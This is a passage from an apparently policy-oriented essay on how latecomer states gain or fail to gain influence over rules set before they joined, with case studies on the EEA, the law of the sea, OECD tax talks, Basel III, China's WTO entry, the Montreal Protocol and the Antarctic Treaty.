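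The 2021 coalition between Labour and the Centre Party followed this pattern. Fossum's *Why a change in government won't change Norway's ambiguous EU policy* explains that Labour regards itself as a guarantor of the EEA Agreement, while the Centre Party opposes it. The coalition kept the agreement and gave its critics a review of how it had worked and a promise to seek exceptions from EU railway rules. Fossum argues that disputes over single measures like this draw attention away from the larger question and so make further integration easier.

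One can reply to Eriksen and Fossum that Norwegians keep choosing this arrangement. Their parliament approved it by a large majority and has rarely divided over the laws that followed. After the 2021 election, parties that supported the existing relationship held 98 of the 169 seats, by Fossum's count. *Norway's European 'Gag Rules'* (Fossum, 2010) cites a 2008 poll in which 62.1% of men and 53.5% of women supported the agreement. Eriksen accepts that referendums and parliamentary decisions produced the result, and calls the agreement "an economic success, and a democratic loss", as the University of Oslo reported.

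Gag rules, under which parties avoid discussing the alternatives, weaken this reply a little because they make the choice less meaningful. But Norwegian parties are free to campaign against the EEA, and the Centre Party won 28 seats in 2021 while doing so. It is therefore hard to argue that anyone forced the EEA on Norwegians, even if they made a poor bargain.

### When does an institution have the right to rule?

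Buchanan and Keohane doubt that consent can settle whether an institution is legitimate, meaning that it has the right to rule. They argue that the consent of a dictatorship that abuses its citizens carries no moral weight, and that requiring every state to consent would let such governments veto valuable institutions. In their view, a legitimate institution normally needs the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights, but that consent is not enough to make it legitimate.

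An institution should also meet three conditions. It must not persist in serious injustice, above all violations of basic human rights. It must bring benefits that no practical alternative would clearly exceed. And it must broadly follow its own procedures and pursue its stated goals. These conditions are deliberately less demanding than full justice, because people need institutions even while they disagree about what justice requires.

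Outsiders often can't tell whether an institution meets the conditions. Buchanan and Keohane therefore want it to justify its policies publicly, release the information that critics need, and be open to revising its goals and even the list of people to whom it answers. They point out that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but mainly to its largest donors, so more accountability of the same kind could make its faults worse.

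EU legislators are in a similar position when their laws reach Norway. They answer to voters in the EU, and a Norwegian bank customer cannot vote them out. Buchanan and Keohane wrote their conditions for global bodies, but the EEA would meet most of them. It would do worst on openness to revision. The EEA Joint Committee constantly updates the annexes, but the rule that Norway has no vote on EU laws has not changed since 1994.

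Lefkowitz (2016) sets a lower standard in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, arguing that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of what they achieve, even if they are undemocratic and did not come from a free and fair agreement. A latecomer might then have good reason to follow a useful rule it did not help write. Buchanan and Keohane's standard does not specify how often an institution should reconsider its rules or who should decide, so members could discuss reform openly for decades without agreeing to any.

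### New states and old law

Norway at least signed the EEA Agreement. Many colonies that became independent after 1945 found that other states already considered them bound by customary international law. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 127 by the end of 1970, and most of the new members had been colonies. A new state could generally decline its former ruler's treaties, except those fixing borders, a principle that a United Nations convention set out in 1978. But lawyers in Europe and North America held that established custom bound new states from the day they became independent.

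A custom does not bind an existing state that objects openly and consistently while the custom is forming. In 1951, the International Court of Justice found that a ten-mile limit on closing off bays did not apply to Norway, partly because Norway had always opposed it. A colony could not object in this way because it was not yet a state.

Some of the old customs were expensive for new states. Western governments insisted that a country taking over a foreign company promptly pay its full value. For a former colony, this could mean buying back mines that the colonial government had given away. Most coastal states had also claimed only three miles of sea, which left foreign fleets free to fish just beyond that limit. Regala, in the *Philippine Law Journal*, was not surprised that new nations were unhappy with several traditional rules, since international law "grew in the Western soil".

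Few of the new states wanted to abandon international law altogether. Georges Abi-Saab, an Egyptian lawyer who wrote about them in the early 1960s, explained that they objected to particular rules, especially those that protected colonial interests. They relied heavily on other rules, such as the equality of states and the ban on interfering in each other's affairs.

The Indian scholar R. P. Anand questioned whether these states were new at all. Asian rulers had made treaties and traded by sea for centuries before Europeans excluded them from the "family of nations" in the nineteenth century. Anand argued that the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius drew on Asian practice in his 1609 defence of the freedom of the seas. If so, some supposed latecomers had helped to found the law before they were excluded from it.

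Antony Anghie's *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* (2005) argues, more radically, that European lawyers developed the idea of sovereignty itself partly through dealings with colonised peoples. Nineteenth-century jurists, for example, denied that African rulers were full members of international society but accepted their signatures on treaties that gave away land. If Anghie is right, changing a few rules cannot remove the bias, because it lies in the basic concepts. His account of the law's origins is persuasive, but sovereignty can still serve the people it once harmed, and former colonies have been among its strongest defenders.

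The orthodox reply was that a new state could not choose which customary rules to accept. Its claim to its territory and the immunity of its diplomats rested on the same customary law as the rules it disliked. If every newcomer chose its own rules, neighbouring states might also have no common rules on shipping or embassies. The Soviet lawyer Grigory Tunkin took a middle position, arguing that a new state could reject particular customs at the outset, but accepted them if it entered into relations with other states without reservations.

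The orthodox reply shows that new states needed some common rules, but not that they needed all of them. A government can respect foreign embassies without accepting a Western formula for compensating mining companies. New states also kept some colonial rules that suited them. In 1964 most African governments pledged to respect the borders they had inherited from colonial powers at independence, because reopening one border could have led to disputes over many others.

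Many new states soon had undemocratic governments, and Buchanan and Keohane would give little weight to the consent of such governments. Pettit likewise holds that only states that represent their people can claim freedom from domination, a view that *The Domination of States* (2016) disputes. One problem with Pettit's view is that people living under a dictator would also lose protection from foreign powers.

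### Rewriting the law of the sea

The new states had their greatest success at the third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea, which ran from 1973 to 1982. The first conference, in 1958, met before most African colonies became independent. The second, in 1960, fell one vote short of agreeing how far a country's territorial sea could extend. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, the ambassador of newly independent Malta, proposed treating the deep seabed as the "common heritage of mankind", and governments soon agreed to reconsider the whole law of the sea.

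About 160 states took part. Developing countries had enough votes to pass a text by a two-thirds majority, but they could not make the United States or the Soviet Union ratify it. The conference therefore agreed to seek consensus and to vote only if that failed. It also treated the convention as a single package, so that no state could accept the parts it liked and reject the rest.

The central bargain traded control of resources for freedom of movement. Coastal states gained a territorial sea of 12 miles and an economic zone of up to 200 miles, in which they control fishing and minerals but must let foreign ships pass. In return, the naval powers kept the right to sail and fly through the world's straits, many of which a 12-mile limit would otherwise have closed to free passage. Latin American countries had claimed 200 miles since the late 1940s, and Kenya developed the idea into a proposal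 for an economic zone in the early 1970s.

The economic zone became customary law before the convention took effect. The United States proclaimed its own zone in 1983, although it had refused to sign the convention, and the International Court of Justice recognised the zone as customary law in 1985. Latecomers had thus helped to create a rule that applied to states outside the treaty. But the landlocked African countries among them gained little, while the United States, France and Australia obtained some of the largest zones in the world.

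The developing countries did worse on seabed mining. The convention created an international authority with its own mining company, and required private companies to share their technology with it. The United States voted against the convention in April 1982, and most other industrial countries declined to ratify it. By November 1993 sixty states had ratified, enough to bring it into force, but nearly all were developing countries without the money or technology to mine the deep sea. The scheme could not work without the industrial countries, so the majority that had won the 1982 vote had to reopen the deal. In 1994 governments adopted a second agreement that removed the duty to share technology and guaranteed the United States a seat on the authority's council if it joined, but the United States still stayed out.

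### What does each argument require?

If the objection is that states did not consent freely, the remedy is to give them a realistic way to refuse or leave. Norway would need to be able to refuse a single EU law without endangering unrelated rights, and to know in advance what trade terms it would have if it left the EEA, but it would not need a vote in the EU.

Pettit's argument implies that the weaker side should get a fair hearing and that the stronger side should be subject to some control. The EU would have to give reasons for rejecting Norway's objections, and an independent body would need the power to overturn an excessive EU response if Norway refused a rule. The arbitration that Switzerland negotiated partly meets these requirements.

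Only a vote on the rules would satisfy Eriksen. The EU gives votes only to members and has invited Norway to become one, so it is mainly up to Norwegian voters whether this demand is met.

Buchanan and Keohane's standard requires that people be able to challenge an institution's rules and see them revised. A scheduled revision is one way to guarantee this, and it would also suit states that did not exist when others made the rules. Founders concede more by agreeing to scheduled revision than by granting a hearing, because they have to defend their bargain at regular intervals. They can reduce the risk by deciding in advance which parts are open to revision and what majority a change needs.

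## Do latecomers given a seat change the rules?

Latecomers with a seat usually win narrow changes, such as a clarification or an exemption, and seldom alter the main rules. Three bodies admitted newcomers after settling much of their rulebook: a tax forum run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries; the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks; and the WTO. All three normally decide by consensus, so in principle any newcomer can block a new rule.

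| | Corporate tax | Banking | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | About 100 countries and territories, from 2016 | More than a dozen economies, most of them emerging, in 2009 | China, in 2001 |
| What they accepted | The whole 2015 package, with reviews of their compliance | The existing standards, with reviews from 2012 | The general rules and a long list of extra obligations |
| What was still open | Detailed guidance and, later, how to tax digital companies | Much of Basel III, the response to the financial crisis | The Doha round, a new set of trade talks |

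### An equal footing on finished rules

Companies can cut their taxes by reporting profits in countries where they do little business. The OECD's *Base erosion and profit shifting (BEPS)* puts the cost to governments at $100 billion to $240 billion a year. The OECD and the G20, a group of large economies, issued 15 measures against the practice in October 2015. More than 60 countries had taken part by then, but several developing countries had joined the meetings only that January, as observers.

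In 2016 the OECD and the G20 opened a new body, the Inclusive Framework, to all other countries. The OECD's recruiting flyer, *Implementing the BEPS Package* (2017), offered "an equal voice" as a reason to join. But according to Kluwer International Tax Blog's *The 11th Meeting of the Inclusive Framework on BEPS* (2021), new members had to commit to the whole 2015 package, and above all to four minimum standards. Development Finance International's *OECD launches inclusive framework to implement BEPS* lists what these cover: the abuse of tax treaties, reports in which large companies break down their figures by country, harmful tax practices and the settling of disputes. Members also pay an annual fee. Poorer countries could get more time, much as applicants to the EU do, but not different standards.

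Countries that stay out only partly escape the rules. The members can identify a "jurisdiction of relevance", a place whose compliance they consider necessary for fair competition, then invite it to commit and review its rules. The EU has also pressed countries to join. Membership grew from 82 at the first meeting in Kyoto in June 2016 to 147 by January 2026.

### What the quiet members won

Corlin Christensen, Hearson and Randriamanalina (2020), in *At the Table, Off the Menu?*, examined how equal the members' footing was. They interviewed 48 negotiators, policymakers and others during late 2019 and 2020, studied attendance records and traced seven decisions, plus an eighth from a UN tax committee for comparison. They found that expanding the membership had little effect on how many lower-income countries attended the technical meetings where officials prepare the rules, and that most members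 were fairly silent. The obstacles included the pace of the talks, the cost of regular trips to Paris and a lack of timely translation.

Attendance records for 2015 to 2019 show that countries outside both the OECD and the G20 made up 67% of the members but sent only 11% of the people at the technical meetings. One official from an emerging economy described reading the papers on the plane and running a department at home while attending. But Corlin Christensen and colleagues found that many governments had joined for technical help or prestige, or because of the EU's pressure, and never intended to influence the standards, so low attendance is not proof of exclusion.

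Some claims of influence are also exaggerated. In 2015 the OECD partly endorsed a simple way of taxing commodity exports, which uses public market prices to check what a mining company charges its own foreign subsidiary. The OECD and an African tax organisation both cited this as a success for developing countries, but Argentina and other large emerging economies had led the effort, the negotiators had weakened the text, and African governments got little use out of it.

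African officials won a clearer victory in 2018. The dispute was about how to divide a company's profit between its head office and a foreign branch. The OECD's preferred method treats them as separate businesses that charge each other market prices. If a branch in an African country earns 100 and the company can deduct 30 for services from its head office, the African country can tax only 70. When the OECD drafted new guidance on branches, African delegates objected several times without result, then jointly withheld their consent just as the meeting was about to agree. The final text stated that the guidance did not extend the method to countries that had not adopted it.

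A smaller rich country had raised the same objection earlier and given up. The African countries succeeded partly because they had met beforehand and agreed a position, so the few delegates who travelled to Paris could speak for 38 countries. But they won protection from the method only for themselves, and countries that already used it continued to do so.

Developing countries made a broader but vaguer gain the following year. A group of them proposed a new way of taxing digital companies that sell in a country without having an office there. The OECD's compromise kept none of the proposal's main technical elements, but it did include a simpler method for pricing certain transactions within a company. An OECD official said the method would not have been included without developing countries, though the official had an interest in saying so. Negotiators from the group also reported that OECD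 staff now sent them papers in advance, which suggests that the staff had begun to take their possible objections seriously.

*At the Table, Off the Menu?* identifies four ways lower-income countries got results: siding with a stronger state, having OECD staff anticipate their needs, forming coalitions, and sending negotiators whose expertise others respected. None depends on the formal equality that the OECD advertised, though the Africans' refusal in 2018 would have had little effect without the consensus rule.

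### The United States reopens the deal

In October 2021, 136 of the 140 members at the time agreed on a global minimum tax of 15% for large multinationals. The accounting firm Deloitte notes that the United States was among them. Congress never adopted the rules, but the other six countries in the G7, a group of rich democracies, did.

Suppose a subsidiary earns 100 in a country that taxes it at 5%. Leaving aside some deductions, another 10 is due to reach the 15% minimum. The country where the subsidiary operates can collect it first. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect it and divide it among themselves. This last rule meant that American companies would owe the tax abroad even if the United States did nothing.

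The Trump administration objected in early 2025. Congress was then considering section 899, which would have raised taxes on investors and companies from countries whose taxes the United States considered unfair. On 28 June the G7 (2025) announced an understanding that would "fully exclude" groups with an American parent from the second and third layers, and called the removal of section 899 "crucial" to it. The seven governments then took the understanding to the Inclusive Framework, and in January 2026 all 147 members accepted a package containing a new exemption. According to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026), the exemption implements the G7's agreement.

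The OECD's announcement, *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2025), describes an exemption for groups whose parent is in any "eligible jurisdiction" with adequate minimum taxes of its own. It does not name the United States, but according to the accounting firm RSM, only the United States qualified when the package was announced.

The rationale for the exemption is that the United States already applies its own minimum taxes to these groups. Another accounting firm, EY (2026), points out that they also still owe the top-up taxes of the countries where they operate. In the example, the low-tax country can still collect its 10. But if it doesn't, no other country can collect it from an American group, whereas Germany could collect it from a German one.

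Campaigners disagree about how much damage this did. Milin and Georges, in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, consider the result flawed but better than abandoning the tax. Tax Justice Network's *The last chance* (2026) accuses rich countries of giving away billions in revenue, their own and other countries', in a body with no voting mechanism. The seven governments had good reason to prefer a weaker tax to a tax war. Any of the other members could have withheld consent, as the Africans did in 2018, but doing so would have risked the minimum tax and American retaliation. All members have the same veto, but a country that can hurt the others can use it much more safely.

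### Taking the subject elsewhere

African governments have meanwhile sought tax negotiations at the United Nations, where developing countries hold a majority of votes. Nigeria introduced the first resolution on behalf of the African Group in 2022. Two years later, governments voted 125 to 9, with 46 abstaining, to start negotiating a tax convention, according to IISD's *UNGA Establishes Negotiating Committee for Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation*. The EU warned that it could not accept decisions by simple majority.

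That question dominated the opening session, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–6 February 2025* (2025). The American delegates said they would oppose the outcome and walked out. Norway and Mexico suggested a two-thirds majority where consensus failed. France and several other European countries wanted decisions by consensus only, and lost by 98 votes to 42. According to EY (2025), the final rule generally requires a simple majority, but decisions on the substance of a protocol (a supplementary treaty on one topic) need two thirds.

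The argument has since moved to whether the new convention should build on the old rules. At the August 2026 session, OECD countries wanted the text to recognise existing agreements on sharing tax information. IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026) reports Kenya's reply that many countries were absent when others wrote those agreements. Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026) judged the session a procedural gain for the African negotiators, without a breakthrough on substance.

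Governments received a revised draft of the UN tax convention on 16 November and began meeting again in Nairobi at the end of the month, according to the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*. The draft obliges them to "explore" measures against harmful tax practices. Zambia, speaking for the African Group, wanted to replace "explore" with "adopt", but Mexico, Switzerland and several EU members opposed the change, according to the running notes in the Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025).

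The convention is due in 2027. A majority can now settle its wording, which it could never do at the OECD. But most multinationals have their headquarters in countries that prefer the OECD's rules, and the treaty would not bind those countries if they refused to ratify it. Developing countries had the same problem with seabed mining after 1982. The UN talks may therefore be most useful as a threat, if they make the OECD's members more willing to compromise in the OECD's own negotiations.

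### Banking: invited while the rules were open

The Basel Committee's newcomers had better timing, because they joined while the Basel III rules were still being developed. Until 2009 the committee was made up of regulators and central bankers from 13 countries, nearly all of them rich and Western. Then the financial crisis, which had begun in the founders' own banks, damaged their claim to expertise. In American Banker's *Basel III Point Man Answers Critics of the Capital Rules*, the committee's departing secretary-general explains that it doubled its membership to 27 countries midway through that work, to match the G20. China, India and Russia were among those that joined.

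Basel III is the committee's reforms to make banks safer. Among other things, it raised the minimum for the best kind of capital, shareholders' money that can absorb losses, from 2% to 4.5% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. The committee published the main text in December 2010, so the new members had more than a year to influence it, but most hardly tried. Regulators from the rich countries had worked together for decades and continued to set the agenda. Many of the newcomers had fewer specialists, and their banks seldom lobbied on the proposals, while large Western banks lobbied constantly.

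The reforms may also have worried emerging economies less, because many of their banks already held more capital than Basel III required and traded fewer of the complicated products that had caused the crisis. A country can stay silent because it is content, so not every unused chance to speak is a loss of influence.

Developing countries did get some relief. In October 2011 the committee eased two capital rules for trade finance, the short-term credit that lets an importer in a poor country pay a foreign supplier. But the World Bank and the WTO had also asked for this, and the G20's leaders had called for a review, so the new members were only partly responsible for the change.

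The latecomers have followed the rules rather well. The committee's reviewers rated China's version of the capital rules compliant in 2013 and the EU's "materially non-compliant" in 2014. A newcomer may gain more from a good reputation with investors than an established financial centre does. The founders evidently felt freer to depart from standards they had helped to write.

*Emerging countries in global financial standard setting* (Walter 2019) seeks to explain why this system has been relatively resilient. One plausible reason is that Basel standards are not legally binding, so a government that dislikes one can soften it at home without contesting it in the committee. Jones and Zeitz show that most countries that never got a seat have done this, applying the last two sets of standards in a shallow and highly selective way. But the Global Solutions Initiative argues that, because finance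 is globalised, these countries can't simply ignore the standards, even where they suit their banks badly.

### Trade: the price of China's admission

The WTO's founding agreement lets a state join "on terms to be agreed" with the existing members. The agreement sets no limit on what those members can demand, so newcomers can end up with stricter obligations than the founders. In practice, each member can ask the newcomer for concessions, and the newcomer has nothing comparable to ask for in return.

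China helped found the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), in the 1940s. The Nationalist government, by then in Taiwan, withdrew in 1950. In 1986 Beijing asked to resume China's place and spent 15 years negotiating, so when it joined the WTO in December 2001, it was a latecomer to an organisation with many more rules.

China's terms of entry to the WTO included several obligations that most members did not have. For 12 years, other members could restrict a surge in imports of a particular Chinese product more easily than a surge from any other member. They reviewed China's compliance every year for eight years, with a final review in the tenth. China also promised to abolish taxes on all exports except 84 listed products. The WTO's general rules do not forbid export taxes, and Argentina, a founding member, has long taxed its soybean exports.

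The promise on export taxes caused the most trouble. China produced much of the world's supply of several industrial minerals, and it taxed and limited their export, which made them cheaper for Chinese factories than for foreign ones. The United States, the EU and Mexico brought a case in 2009 over nine raw materials, including bauxite and zinc. China defended some of its export taxes partly on environmental grounds, since mining and processing cause heavy pollution. Article XX of the GATT allows exceptions to protect health or conserve natural resources.

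In January 2012 the Appellate Body, then the WTO's highest court, ruled that China could not use Article XX to justify these taxes, because the sentence in which China gave up export taxes listed its own exceptions and did not mention the GATT's general ones. In 2009 the Appellate Body had let China invoke Article XX over another entry commitment, on imported books and films, because that clause referred to China's right to regulate trade. China's access to an exception open to every member therefore depended on how its negotiators had worded each commitment a decade earlier.

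China lost again in 2014, in a case over rare earths (metals used in magnets and electronics), tungsten and molybdenum. The panel that first heard the case followed the earlier ruling, although one of its three members disagreed. The panel added that China's export taxes would have failed the test in Article XX even if the article had applied. China was allowed to invoke the article for its export quotas but lost on those too, because they did more to favour Chinese industry than to conserve resources. The lack of an exception for export taxes probably did not change the result, but it would also stop China from using an export tax with a sound environmental purpose. China ended the quotas and the taxes in 2015.

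A latecomer can learn from an earlier one's experience. Russia finished its entry talks in late 2011, after China's first defeat before a panel. Like China, Russia accepted limits on export taxes, but its terms let it depart from them in accordance with the GATT.

### What China did with its vote

China has not used its WTO membership to remove its extra obligations. The special import restrictions and the reviews ended because its terms of entry set end dates for them. Its promise on export taxes has no end date and still applies, and the members who asked for it would have to agree to any change.

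China did gain influence over new rules. Ministers approved its entry at the Doha meeting that launched a new round of trade talks. By July 2008 China was one of seven members meeting as a small group to try to settle the round. It sided with India, which wanted poor countries to be able to raise tariffs when farm imports surged. The United States thought the proposed safeguard was too easy to use, and the talks collapsed. Draft texts would have given recent entrants, including China, smaller tariff cuts and more time to make them, but the round never concluded.

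China has had less success in creating rules. It was an early promoter of an agreement to make foreign investment easier, which more than 120 members came to support, but India and other members blocked its adoption as a WTO agreement in February 2024. Because decisions require consensus, a latecomer's veto is as strong as a founder's, but it is also hard for a latecomer to get anything new adopted, since any other member can block it.

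The largest changes came from outside the normal process. The United States blocked the appointment of new Appellate Body judges until, in December 2019, too few remained to hear appeals. A losing government can now file an appeal that no one can hear, unless it has agreed to another procedure. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began to require export licences for several rare earths. This requirement gave China more leverage than any vote at the WTO had.

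### Why is the voice so weak?

Lack of expertise explains part of the pattern, mainly in tax and banking. Good Authority describes how political appointees in Zambia negotiated tax treaties in the 1970s without considering the lost revenue. Three decades later, the country's tax officials hoped to reopen those treaties, but the politicians above them paid little attention. A country in that position can send a good expert to Paris and still have no instructions to give them. Lack of expertise does not explain China's case, because China has plenty of trade lawyers and they still could not get it out of its entry terms.

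Control of the agenda matters in all three bodies, because whoever writes the first draft decides what the others have to argue against. An official involved in the tax talks said the real issue was who got to shape the papers at the start, and gave an example in which the first three calls went to the United States, India and Nigeria. The Indian and Nigerian delegates were called because the staff respected them, so a latecomer can reach this stage without great economic power. Latecomers still start at a disadvantage because, as the Tax Justice Network observes, they have to argue for changing the status quo, which is harder than defending it.

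Small groups do much of the drafting, since 147 delegations cannot write a text together. Giving newcomers places in these groups is of limited help. An OECD (2025) membership list shows that by September 2025 Jamaica co-chaired the tax forum's Steering Group with Britain, and Nigeria, Senegal and Zambia had seats. Yet the G7, which includes Britain but none of the other four, had already agreed on the principle of the American exemption in June.

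The lack of another forum probably matters most for large changes, because a state that cannot negotiate elsewhere has little to threaten the others with. African countries used expertise and coalitions to get a protective sentence in 2018. The United States got an exemption from a tax it had agreed to, because it could retaliate if the others refused. Britain got its rebate only when the other members needed its signature. Lower-income countries have seldom had comparable leverage. The UN talks are an attempt to gain it, and they will succeed only if the OECD's members come to fear being left outside a convention that everyone else applies.

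## How have treaties let later members revise rules, and did the founding deal survive?

Some treaties explicitly give later members power over revisions, so those members depend less on threats or a rival forum. Later members helped speed up the phase-out of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They also helped end most commercial whaling, against the wishes of several countries that had written the whaling treaty. But they have never amended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

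### Ozone: dates that can move

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the part of the atmosphere that blocks harmful ultraviolet radiation. Under its modest first targets, countries had to hold their use of CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. Developing countries that used very little could delay compliance by ten years.

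Under Article 2(9) of the updated *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the parties can change the size and timing of these cuts by adjustment. Proposals require at least six months' notice. The parties must first try to reach consensus and may vote only as a last resort. Their decision binds every party without ratification and normally takes effect six months after the official notification. But controlling a new chemical requires an amendment under Article 2(10).

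At a meeting in London in June 1990, the parties used both procedures. They agreed by adjustment to end the use of the original CFCs by 2000 instead of halving it. This took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). They added ten more CFCs and two solvents by amendment. The amendment needed 20 ratifications and did not take effect until 10 August 1992, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). Even then, it applied only to countries that had ratified it.

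### From consumption to a double majority

The founders originally gave the largest users of these chemicals the most power over adjustments. A proposal needed two thirds of the votes, and its supporters had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption. Rich countries used 88% of all CFCs at the time, according to *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010), so a few of them could block any adjustment, while poorer countries' consumption carried little weight.

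The founders made one part of their deal, the cut to 50%, harder to loosen than to tighten. A clause in one version of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) let the parties cancel the cut only if countries with two thirds of the votes and two thirds of consumption agreed.

In 1990 the parties replaced the consumption threshold for adjustments with a double majority. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)*, an adjustment still needs two thirds of the parties present and voting, but these must now include a majority of the developing countries entitled to the ten-year delay and a majority of the other parties.

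Suppose 60 parties had voted in 1990, 23 of them developing countries that had the delay, which is close to the actual balance. An adjustment would have needed 40 votes under either rule. The 37 other parties could have passed one with the support of three developing countries under the old rule, but would have needed twelve under the new one.

The rule now protects rich countries more. Developing countries make up almost three quarters of the protocol's 198 parties, so they could reach two thirds without any rich country's vote. But they still need a majority of the rich countries.

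The founders' main worry was cost, and these two groups reflect who pays for the phase-out and who receives help with it. They do not correspond to founders and latecomers. Mexico, for example, is a developing country and was the first to ratify the protocol.

### How India and China came in

India and China had refused to join on the 1987 terms. They used few CFCs but had over a third of the world's population, and by 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four. Pfluger cites a projection that growing use in India, China, Brazil and Indonesia would raise CFC production to double its 1986 level even if all four obeyed the protocol. The founders therefore could not protect the ozone layer without India and China. Both demanded that rich countries pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals.

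The London meeting gave developing countries much of what they wanted. It created a fund of $160 million for three years, which could grow by up to $80 million as more countries joined, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). The fund was to cover the agreed extra costs of compliance. Margaret Thatcher offered at least $9 million from Britain, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. If a developing country could not meet its obligations because money or technology had not arrived, it could notify the other parties, and it would not face non-compliance proceedings until they had considered its case.

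A committee of seven developing countries and seven others runs the fund, and the two groups take turns chairing it. A decision needs two thirds of the votes, or ten of the fourteen if everyone votes, including at least four from each group, so four members of either group can block it. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee*, this rule is meant to prevent either donors or recipients from dominating.

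At the end of the London meeting, India's representative said the original protocol had discriminated against developing countries but the new text "met many of their concerns". China's representative promised to recommend it at home. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later.

Trade restrictions put some pressure on India and China to join. The protocol banned parties from importing the controlled chemicals from non-members and, from 1993, from exporting to them. Pfluger concludes that India, which feared dependence on foreign technology, joined to obtain the aid and avoid these restrictions. The amendment gave India no firm right to the technology, since it only obliges parties to take "every practicable step" towards transferring it on fair terms. India and China still got better terms than Gruber's reluctant latecomers, probably because, unlike those latecomers, they could harm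 the founders by staying out.

The founders got these two members to join by giving them money and voting power, without weakening the targets. They also tried to limit the precedent. One major contributor said the fund should not serve as a model for other negotiations, and the amendment contains a similar reservation.

### What the parties did with the procedure

The parties have adjusted the protocol at seven meetings since 1990, most recently in 2018. In 1992 they moved the deadline for ending CFC use in richer countries from 2000 to 1996. In 2007 they turned to HCFCs, which had replaced many CFCs but still did some damage to the ozone layer. Although China had become the largest producer, developing countries agreed to end most of their HCFC use by 2030 instead of 2040. They expected the fund to help pay for the change. Latecomers thus accepted a stricter rule than the one they had joined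 under, and no country had to ratify it.

HFCs, another group of substitutes, do not harm the ozone layer but warm the climate. In 2009, Micronesia and Mauritius, two small island states that had joined the protocol in the 1990s, proposed that it control HFCs too. This required an amendment, since HFCs were not on any of the protocol's lists. India and several other countries resisted for years, then obtained a later schedule than most developing countries. The parties adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016.

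By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The other 22 did not have to follow it. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties had met their first targets and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. At their 2026 meeting, the parties also agreed to replenish the fund with $695 million, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

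It is hard to say how much of this success is due to the double majority, because the parties have always adopted adjustments by consensus, without a vote. The rule may still matter, since each group knows that the other can block a proposal and so has reason to compromise early. The problem was also unusually manageable. A few companies made most CFCs, substitutes soon became available, and the cost of helping poorer countries was modest. Pfluger doubts that the same conditions will exist for another treaty, so copying the voting rule for AI may not bring the same success.

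### Antarctica: a vote that newcomers must earn

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 divides its members into those that make decisions, called Consultative Parties, and those that only attend meetings. The twelve original signatories are permanent Consultative Parties, even if they stop doing research in Antarctica. Any other member of the United Nations may join the treaty, but under Article IX(2) it is a Consultative Party only while it shows its interest through "substantial" scientific research there, for instance by building a station or sending an expedition.

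Applicants must also join the treaty's environmental protocol and win the consent of every existing Consultative Party (Ferrada 2026, *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*). Once admitted, a newcomer has the same power as a founder. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a measure.

India and Brazil entered the group together in September 1983. India had joined the treaty only the month before and had sent two expeditions but not yet opened its first station. The founders had a political reason to be lenient. Malaysia was campaigning for the United Nations to take up Antarctica because it thought a small club should not control the continent. India had tried to raise the subject there in the 1950s. It became harder to call the Consultative Parties a rich countries' club once two of the largest developing countries belonged to it.

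The founding bargain of the Antarctic Treaty set aside the territorial claims of seven founders without requiring them to give up those claims. Newcomers have not changed this, unsurprisingly, since any founder could block them. The largest later change was the ban on mining in the 1991 environmental protocol. It came about mainly because two founders, Australia and France, refused in 1989 to ratify a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions.

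By 2026 the Antarctic Treaty had 58 parties, of which 29 were Consultative Parties (the 12 founders and 17 newcomers). The Consultative Parties last admitted a new member, the Czech Republic, in 2014. At a meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026, they considered Belarus, Canada and Türkiye but admitted none. A procedural problem delayed Colombia's application until 2027. The Lowy Institute's *Antarctic diplomacy hits another iceberg* reports that Türkiye seemed to come close in talks behind the scenes.

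The objections are partly about science. Russia doubted that Canada did enough research, given that Canada has no dedicated Antarctic infrastructure. At the 2024 meeting, some parties similarly pointed to the "few scientific and national operational activities" that Canada had reported (quoted in Shibata 2024). Other parties had concerns about the quality of Belarus's research.

But the war in Ukraine also plays a large part. Ukraine, which gained a vote in 2004, blocked Belarus's application in 2024 because Belarus supported Russia's invasion, according to the director of Ukraine's National Antarctic Scientific Center. Ferrada argues that the applications of Belarus and Canada have become politically linked, so opposition to one makes opposition to the other more likely. A latecomer can therefore veto another latecomer's application for reasons that have little to do with Antarctica.

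### Chemical weapons: a list that can grow

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has separate procedures for changing its main text and its technical annexes. An amendment to the main text fails if any member votes against it at the conference that considers it. If it passes, every member that voted for it must ratify it. Article XV provides a quicker procedure for administrative and technical changes to the annexes, including the lists of chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection.

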